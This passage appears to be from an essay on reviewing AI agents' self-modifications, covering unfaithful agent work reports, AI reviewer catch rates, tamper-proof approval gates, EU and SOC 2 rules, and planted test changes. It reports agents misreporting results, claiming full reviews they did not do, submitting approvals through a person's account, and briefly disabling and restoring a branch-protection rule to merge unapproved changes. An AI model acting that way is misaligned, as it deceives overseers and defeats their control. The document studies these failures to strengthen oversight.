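The agent might summarize its change as "Temporary files can now be cleared without waiting for an answer. All other deletions still need the owner's consent." Both sentences are true. But the agent did not know that anyone kept results in a temporary folder, so it wrote a faulty rule and a reassuring summary that doesn't mention the files in "tmp_results".

Agents' summaries are also often wrong about what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers in real sessions. In 37% of them, the agent's own records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. In a case from the same collection of sessions, an agent said its fix would create a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every command for creating a table because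 each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

*AgentSWE* (2026) comes closer to self-modification because it tests whether agents can build and improve other agents. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its log contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions that it had recorded for the version it delivered, so an approver who read only the report would not have known about them.

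Agents may describe their edits better than they describe the results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests generally matched the code, slightly more closely than people's did. But the paper measured similarity in meaning, so a description that left out one deleted check could still score well.

An agent's admission of a problem deserves more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

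A summary is still useful as a list of claims to check, and software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed false reports and false alarms. Like human reviewers, the model behind the detector did better when told what to look for. It scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

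The reasoning a model writes out before acting is also becoming a less reliable way to monitor it, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How many wrong changes AI reviewers accept

An operator can also have a second model review each proposal. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 repairs that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after running stricter tests and checking every result. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests or any messages from the agent that wrote the repair.

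Each model reviewed every repair at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong repairs accepted, low effort | Wrong repairs accepted, high effort | Correct repairs rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

At medium effort, Opus accepted 47% of the wrong repairs and cost about nine cents per review. In the benchmark's records, about 17% of the Django repairs that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed repairs with that error rate at medium effort, about 9% of those it accepted would still be wrong. That is a real improvement for the price, but not enough to rely on Opus's review alone.

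The models may be better reviewers than these figures suggest. For each of the 55 wrong repairs, another model judged whether the original bug report required the behavior that the stricter test checked. It judged that the report clearly required the behavior for only 6 repairs and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of those six, though six cases are too few to conclude much from.

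A model accepted a wrong repair in 290 reviews. In 111 of these, it described the defect but accepted the repair anyway. It may have judged that the defect did not matter or that the bug report did not cover it, and it may sometimes have been right. It raised no concern at all in only 106 of the 290. Models also sorted the reviews into these groups, and no person checked the results.

Whoever approves the change should see the AI reviewer's findings as well as its verdict. In reviews of wrong repairs, models rejected the repair 41% of the time, but either rejected it or named the defect 64% of the time. However, reading the findings takes time, and the study does not count how often the models raised similar concerns about correct repairs. Most of the rejections were easy to check, because 216 of the 232 included a demonstration, such as an input that produced the wrong output.

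Running the same reviewer again adds little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the repairs a second time, it never changed its verdict. Adding a second model helps more, but less than you would expect from its own catch rate. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong repairs and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses were unrelated, they would have rejected about 42 between them. They rejected only 34, because they tended to miss the same ones.

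An AI reviewer may also say that it read everything when it did not. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The operator's software can record which files the AI reviewer opened and attach the list to its findings.

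### Faults that need outside knowledge

Reviewers who have only the code cannot detect some faults. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do is checking the code against itself. Zietsman planted bugs in short functions and had models review each function five times. Claude found all the textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run.

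It did much worse when the error broke a field-specific convention. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five runs and stated the wrong values as the official rule, while Gemini caught it every time. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Four models from three families reviewed it, and none found the error in any run.

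These were small experiments with planted bugs. Tests written for the correct behavior caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote those tests knowing where the bugs were. An accident in one experiment was more informative. Some functions at first had descriptions that stated the convention, so the reviewer could find the bug just by comparing the code with its description. Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to test what the model knew by itself.

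An operator can do the reverse and give the AI reviewer the rules that apply. In the shared-disk example, the line "Researchers sometimes keep their only copy of results in temporary folders" would probably be enough for a model to object to the new rule. But someone has to know that this happens and think to write it down.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their reviewers

Companies that sell coding agents also use AI reviewers, and the figures below come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's system, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate agent to decide whether individual actions, such as a command that needs network access, can go ahead. It does not review lasting changes. Of a typical 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven, and in four of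 those seven cases the coding agent found a safer way to continue.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and is not designed to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. They say they used a separate agent because the main agent is working to finish the user's task and may treat a request for approval as another obstacle.

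Anthropic sells a system in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request and check one another's findings. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. These figures show that the system raises few false alarms, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses.

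That product leaves approval to a person, but the team that makes Claude Code now lets some changes through without human approval. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) reports that a classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers, and that changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by over 40%. Better models or more careful releases could explain part of that fall. The team also can't reverse a faulty change until somebody notices the fault, and a missing safeguard may go unnoticed for months.

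### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. Reading agents' code properly takes too long, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read less carefully. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and that people step in when the agent is unsure or the risk is high.

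The evidence on human attention supports the first half of this argument. Testers who saw a dangerous command in a permission prompt rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The second half, that agents already do the job as well as people, has weaker support. *The End of Code Review* relies on existing research, and in the later experiment by Shen and colleagues, no more than 55% of the wrong repairs were caught in any setting.

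The reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Monperrus accepts this objection and suggests requiring several different models to agree. That helps with some faults, as Gemini's result on the fuel reserves showed, but not with the medical codes that every model missed. The developer paddo reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These figures come from one person's logs, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

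Another objection is that someone has to be accountable for a change that does harm. Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person to answer for the decision. But naming a person does not by itself catch faults, so accountability is a better reason to make a person responsible for the decision than to have them read every line.

The objection I find most convincing is that the operator knows things no model has been told. Monperrus makes an exception for changes that can only be judged against requirements the agents have never seen. This exception may be small for ordinary code, but it covers many self-modifications, because judging them often depends on what the operator wants to let the agent do. For example, an AI reviewer can't learn from a test or published standard whether a particular company is willing to let an agent delete files without asking.

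Shared blind spots are also a bigger problem when an agent proposes a change to itself, because the reviewer may run on the same model. In Irregular's experiment, the agent's retraining would also have changed any reviewer that ran on the shared model. The reviewer should therefore run on a separate model that the agent cannot change, preferably one from another developer.

So Monperrus's argument is stronger than the objections when tests can show whether a change works, as with a faster log reader or a tool that retries downloads. The objections are stronger for changes to permissions, safeguards and general instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code team makes a similar distinction for ordinary code. Fung (2026) says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that the team still wants human experts to review legal risk, trust boundaries and security-sensitive code.

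An approver may have the relevant knowledge but not use it, so the file should present the operator's decision as a direct question, such as "May the agent delete other people's temporary files without asking?"

### Who should review first

When the AI reviewer goes first, it can find routine faults, and the agent can fix them before a person reviews the change. The Claude Code team works this way. The danger is anchoring, which means that people's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see. An approver who reads "no problems found" may check the change less carefully.

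If the person reviews the change first, the AI's verdict cannot influence them, but they spend time on faults that the AI would have found quickly. In a blind review, the person and the AI each judge the change without seeing the other's verdict, and an objection from either one holds the change back. Neither verdict can influence the other, but the review takes as much of the person's time as going first.

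A rough calculation shows how much anchoring could matter. Suppose the AI catches 53% of harmful changes, as Opus did at medium effort, and the person catches 46%, as instructed reviewers did with the data leak. If their misses are unrelated and the person reviews without seeing the AI's verdict, the two together catch about 75%. If seeing the AI's approval halves the person's catch rate, they catch 64% together. If the person always follows the AI, the combined rate is 53% and the human review adds nothing. The real figures would probably be lower, because people and models are likely to find some of the same faults hard to spot.

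Nobody has measured which of these is closest to what happens when people approve self-modifications. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zietsman had people act on the AI's reviews. Anthropic's figures come from a team that has the AI review first, so they cannot show whether another order would work better. Yan's experiment with a filtering model did not test anchoring either, because participants never saw the model's opinion of the requests it sent them.

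Until there is better evidence, blind review makes sense for the few changes that affect permissions or safeguards. The approver can record a decision before opening the AI reviewer's findings, then revise the decision if the findings reveal something new. For other changes, the AI reviewer can go first, and the approver can see its findings without its verdict. An operator who randomizes the order can later check whether approvers object less often after seeing the AI's review.

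Having the AI review changes before the human does also gives the agent many chances to satisfy the AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. That many rounds may improve a change, or they may teach the agent which wording the reviewer accepts. The approver should be able to see the number of rounds and what the AI objected to in the first one. The AI reviewer should not see the agent's explanation until it has judged the change, since a persuasive summary could influence a model as well as a person.

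## Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach and recording who decided

A careful review is wasted if the agent can alter the tests, approve its own proposal or install a different version from the one a person read. An approval is reliable only if the operator's software enforces five conditions.

| Condition | What enforces it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot edit the tests. | The gate runs its own copy, which the agent's account can only read. | The tests differ from the last version a person approved. |
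| The agent cannot edit the gate. | Only people's accounts can change its settings, and a separate system logs every change. | A setting changes just before a proposal takes effect and changes back afterward. |
| The agent cannot edit the approval record. | Another system stores the record and accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. | A change is in service without a matching entry. |
| The agent cannot use the reviewer's credentials. | The agent has its own account, and only the reviewer holds the login that can approve. | The agent's logs contain the command that submitted an approval. |
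| The approved version is the one that takes effect. | The approval names an exact version, and the deployment software refuses any other. | The version in service is not the one named. |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it can identify an exact version because changing even a comma produces a different hash. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a lender's self-modifying compliance program whose gate recorded the hashes of the old and new versions before any change took effect. Each record also contained the hash of the previous record, so deleting or reordering records would break the chain. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent cannot write. Matching hashes don't guarantee matching behavior, because the supplier of a hosted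 model can change the model while the harness stays the same.

Once the tests are locked, somebody has to keep them up to date. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a regulator reinterpreted a rule, and the program began to raise too many false alarms. While the gate's test cases still followed the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exact repair needed. Once the test cases followed the new rule, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those increased errors on cases withheld from the gate. The design relies on a person to write the new rule. The simulation included no language model and no human approver, so it shows how such a gate can work but not how it would hold up against a capable agent.

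### 263 approved merges at a fintech startup

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, the condition about credentials was not met, even though the records looked perfect. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work there by Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged them. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own, so the sessions used Manji's.

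The agents were mostly changing the company's product rather than themselves, but the finding still applies well to self-modification, because an operator could easily run a gate for self-modification on the same platform with the same accounts. The agents also changed the settings of the gate that governed their own work.

Manji compared the GitHub records of all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. A search of the transcripts found the commands that had submitted approvals and merges, and Manji matched each one to its GitHub event. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

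Manji also recomputed from the records whether each merge had met the company's rule, without relying on GitHub to have enforced it. A merge passed if both of these were true beforehand:

- An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that was merged, and had not withdrawn or replaced that approval.
- The latest run of the required tests on that version had finished and passed.

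Checking all 786 pull requests takes only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could run the check on a schedule. The results below exclude automatic updates to outside software packages.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could usually skip approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, when agents sometimes switched enforcement off | 59 | 41 |
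| From 3 October, into the main version of the code | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, elsewhere | 10 | 4 |

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main version had a valid approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried signs of an agent's work, so agents had both written the change and submitted its approval, although the record showed two people.

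Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the sessions, but kept no record of which. Nobody can now find out whether a person decided any given one of the 71 merges. The other 192 had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their machines, so agents may have submitted some of those approvals too.

### How changes got past the gate

The most worrying cause of the merges that broke the rule was that the agents' account could also change the gate. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine unapproved changes with its helpers, and then restored the rule. Four days later a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and put the setting back ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings that morning and again that evening would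 have found nothing wrong, so the operator needs a log of every change to them.

Another script checked a summary of the test results instead of the required test. It recorded four merges as passing when none had passed.

The gate did not cover all merges. On 14 October an agent merged seven related changes into working branches (separate copies of the code where changes are prepared) in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an older version and the tests had not yet started. This broke no company rule, and the combined change later went through a proper approval and test before it entered the main version. But in the history, those six merges appear under the technical lead's name, with approvals that no longer applied.

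Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji counted 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents, and software fully enforced only three.

The condition about versions held wherever the gate applied. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub canceled approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed after the approval. For 29 of the 106 canceled approvals, the only cause was an update to bring the branch into line with the main version, so the rule also makes reviewers repeat work.

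### What the two engineers said they read

Manji asked both engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests. On a five-point scale of agreement, one chose 3 and the other 4. The engineer who chose 3 uses review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. This engineer's approval means that a person examined the review agents' findings and accepted the change, and a company that relies on it should say so.

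Both engineers thought their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. The first engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, even though the automatic check had passed. Reapproving a change after a routine update took almost no effort and added little.

The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should reject the change until the condition is met.

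### How far one company's experience goes

The study covers one company with three people, and the strict period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Part of the history of the gate's settings comes from a log that agents helped to write. We therefore can't use the 27% to predict what other companies would find. But the main result is based on platform records and transcripts rather than memory, and it is unflattering to the company that published it. The same gap can occur wherever agents use a person's account.

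Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, but that is not enough on GitHub, where an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The gate should count approvals only from a list of people, and only people should be able to change its settings. The record should also include who made the decision, entered through a channel the agent can't write to. Bashi AI had not adopted these proposals when Manji wrote.

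### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

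According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, which is the organization that uses the system, must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider and the deployer. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the people who may over-rely on the system usually work for the deployer.

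Article 14 is strictest about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Except in some police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If an agent confirmed matches through a person's account, as at Bashi AI, the record would appear to show compliance, but the deployer would still be breaking the law.

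These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### When a self-modification falls under the Act

Neither article requires a person to approve each change that an agent makes to itself. Most self-modifications by an ordinary coding agent would fall outside the high-risk rules, because the agent's purpose is not on the high-risk list. A high-risk agent needs a new assessment if a change to it is a "substantial modification", which means that the provider did not plan for the change in the original assessment and that it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

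If an agent that ranks applicants for shop jobs proposes to retry failed downloads, that is routine maintenance, but rewriting its instructions so that it also ranks employees for promotion changes its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft among others, treats a similar extension as likely to be a substantial change. It also lists new tools, revised system prompts, altered safeguards and changes to human oversight among the changes that may affect compliance. An agent's proposal to drop its own approval step could therefore require a new assessment of the whole system.

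There is an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include the 2026 amendments. The exemption resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices. Akhtyamov argues that a fixed list of permitted edits and a fixed acceptance rule would qualify, but no regulator has reviewed that argument. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that wants to make a range of changes is the first to judge whether they are acceptable.

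A deployer should also be careful about what it approves, because under the Act a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A retailer that approves a large self-modification by a hiring agent it bought might become the agent's provider in this way, although there is no settled guidance yet on how the rule applies when an agent makes the change.

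None of this works without a record of the agent's versions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that nobody can measure whether a running agent has been substantially modified unless someone has defined its state.

### What a SOC 2 auditor would ask

Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Manji explains that SOC 2's criterion on changes, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. It does not require a second person to review each change. Bashi AI chose that rule itself and then had to show that it followed it.

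CC8.1 applies whether or not a system is high-risk under European law. If an agent is part of the audited service, its changes to itself would presumably count like any others. In an emergency, CC8.1 also allows approval after the change, under a recorded procedure. Bashi AI had 17 merges that broke its rule during a security repair and the days around it. Thirteen were approved later and four never were, and an auditor would treat those two groups differently.

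By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached customers. Manji expects an auditor would read the approvals as the technical lead's, and proposes to disclose how they were made. No auditor has yet examined the evidence.

### Whether requiring approval can make things worse

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a human reviewer technically complies with Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It may not even comply, since the article requires effective oversight. But the article includes no measure of effectiveness, so a company whose reviewers approve everything without checking it could easily believe that it complies.

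*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and finds that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can do this effectively. People follow bad advice from algorithms and often override good advice. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check, so a law that asks people to be aware of it may do little to reduce it.

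Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful because it leads people to accept doubtful systems. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had serious worries about a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges exercised discretion. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

The same could happen with self-modification. Suppose a company lets an agent rewrite its refund rules only because a person must approve each change. If the agent proposes 100 harmful changes and the approver stops 14, the other 86 take effect. Without the approval gate, the company would have kept the rules fixed and avoided the harmful changes, though it would also have lost the good ones.

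There are good replies to Green, some in the same article. Staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and Green accepts that research could probably improve oversight. Results also depend on how people review. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, one sentence of guidance made reviewers far better at finding security flaws.

A more important reply is that Green criticizes a different kind of human oversight, in which a person exercises judgment at the moment an algorithm decides a particular case, such as whether to release one defendant. Someone who approves a self-modification is deciding how the agent will handle every later case, and can take days over it, run tests and consult colleagues. This is closer to Green's recommendation that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human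 oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

That reply applies to an approval gate only if the operator has such evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. All 263 merges at Bashi AI would have passed a checklist. Green's argument is therefore very strong against a company that uses a gate it hasn't tested to justify letting an agent change itself, but weaker against adding a gate to an agent that would be changing itself anyway.

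### Who gets the blame

Approval also attaches a person's name to the change. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

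One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room did not show them the water level directly, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks, but early headlines blamed human error. An approver who sees only an agent's own summary of a change is in a similar position. If the summary leaves out a deleted safeguard, the approver is still recorded as the person who made the decision.

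Elish does not claim that this always happens. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer and its software, not to the technicians. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not court rulings. And sometimes the record names the right person, as at Bashi AI, where it named the person who had set up the agents and given them the account, and who could have stopped them at any time.

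It is fair to hold approvers responsible for a change if they had time to examine it, reliable evidence about it and the power to refuse it. The AI Act similarly requires that overseers have authority and support. Someone who must clear sixty requests in a morning and can't pause the agent has none of these. The approval record can protect such an approver if it includes what they saw and how many other requests arrived that day. It should also name whoever decided that the agent could change itself, since that person had more control over the outcome than the approver did.

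## Measuring whether the sign-off stops anything

An approval record can list the right person, the exact version and a passing test even if the reviewer would have approved anything. To find out what reviewers stop, an operator can submit changes it knows are harmful as if they were ordinary proposals, and never let them take effect. The share of these planted changes that reviewers reject directly measures their catch rate.

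*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask leading AI companies how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Some companies have let outsiders test their automatic monitors with planted failures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the cases those monitors pass to them. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts used hired testers, not a company's own reviewers.

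### Why approval rates and review times are only hints

The sign-off log already provides several figures, including the approval rate. A 97% approval rate could come from a careless reviewer or from a careful one who sees few harmful changes. The rejection rate is 100% minus the approval rate, so it adds no information, and a high one may only mean that the reviewer is fussy about wording.

Time per decision can show that a review did not happen, since nobody reads 40 lines of instructions in three seconds, but it can't show whether a review was any good. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work through a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A drop in review time may therefore come from better tools, less careful reading or something else.

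Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared such signs with what reviewers caught. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent to write short functions, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. One function, for example, ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

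The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference may be the time the repair took. High confidence did not reliably mean the defect was fixed, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained.

A log of reviewers' activity would also have been misleading. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers checked beyond the required tests, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they overlooked what it meant.

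### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with planting test cases. In threat image projection, their software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the false image. Under European rules, screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

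In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, they split each person's results into two halves and checked whether the same people did well in both. About 100 images per person were enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but a decision with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, called for about 200.

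By the last six months, even a rough division of the screeners took 189 images. The average score had risen so far that most screeners were near the maximum and hard to tell apart. They may have improved at the job or come to recognize the images, and the data could not separate the two.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on planted images did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images will probably miss more than one real item in ten.

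One reason is that planted images can look fake, so screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. After a correction for how the researchers had picked the images, 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a knife that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

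Another side effect is that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which also cover hand searches and the rest of the checkpoint process.

### Planted faults in software and planted cancers in a hospital

Programmers have planted faults in software since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM developed the technique to estimate how many real faults remain in a program, according to *Software Quality*. In an example from Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding*, testers find 15 of 20 planted faults. If they also find 30 real faults and are equally good at finding both kinds, those 30 are three-quarters of the real faults, so about ten remain.

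The same estimate works for an approval gate. If reviewers reject half of the planted changes and also reject three real harmful ones, they have probably approved about three more real harmful ones.

The test is weak because it assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Andrews (2005) concluded that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while machine-made mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults. At the airport, the planted items were too easy to find. An operator therefore can't assume that the test always errs in the same direction, and the best protection is to base planted changes on harmful changes that agents have actually proposed.

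A hospital study shows how to plant test cases in skilled work without disrupting it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name and history and kept it out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file a final report of an abnormality learned that the case was a test. None of the 14 reported recognizing a test case before being told.

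Radiologists missed far fewer of these cancers in a session where half the cases were cancers. An operator who gives reviewers a batch of planted changes in one sitting may likewise overestimate how many they would catch in normal work. Each radiologist saw only about eight test cases, so the study measured the whole practice rather than individuals. Most operators of approval gates will also have to measure their reviewers as a group.

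### Planting changes in an approval queue

Nobody seems to have published results from planting self-modifications to test whether a company's own approvers would reject them, so the advice below comes from other fields.

To make a good planted change, the operator starts with a real one and adds a flaw. For instance, they might take a useful rewrite of the refund instructions and remove the check that the name on the order matches the customer. The reviewer receives the change on the usual form, with an explanation written by the agent, because reviewers also have to resist persuasive explanations. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor.

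Someone other than the reviewers keeps the list of planted changes, and the deployment software blocks every version on that list, even if a reviewer approves it. The agent should not see the planted changes, because it may learn from them.

Reviewers should know, as airport screeners do, that some harmful changes are planted, but not when they will appear. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who suspect a test behave differently, so the measured catch rate will probably be better than reviewers' everyday performance. Planting also makes harmful changes more common. If 1.3% of the real requests are harmful and the operator adds planted ones at 3%, reviewers see harmful changes more than three times as often. That may keep them more alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the planting continues.

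Telling reviewers how they did may also help. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues saw their results halfway through, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that. The effect of a warning may also be brief. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Although those 11 tasks came from just six people, it would be wise to space planted changes irregularly, so that one does not put reviewers on guard for the next.

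### How many planted changes are enough

If reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted changes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Even if they catch all 30, their miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because reviewers who miss one harmful change in ten have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

| Planted changes | 95% interval if reviewers catch half | Highest plausible miss rate if they miss none |
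|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | 26% |
| 30 | 31–69% | 10% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 3% |
| 300 | 44–56% | 1% |

Thirty harmful changes are enough to expose many rubber stamps, because the test only has to compare how often reviewers reject harmful changes with how often they reject good ones. If reviewers rejected 3% of both, they would catch about one of the 30 harmful changes, and the chance of catching four or more would be 1.2%. Four catches are therefore good evidence that they reject harmful changes more often than good ones. Reviewers who reject 30% of good changes would have to catch 14 of the 30 to give similar evidence.

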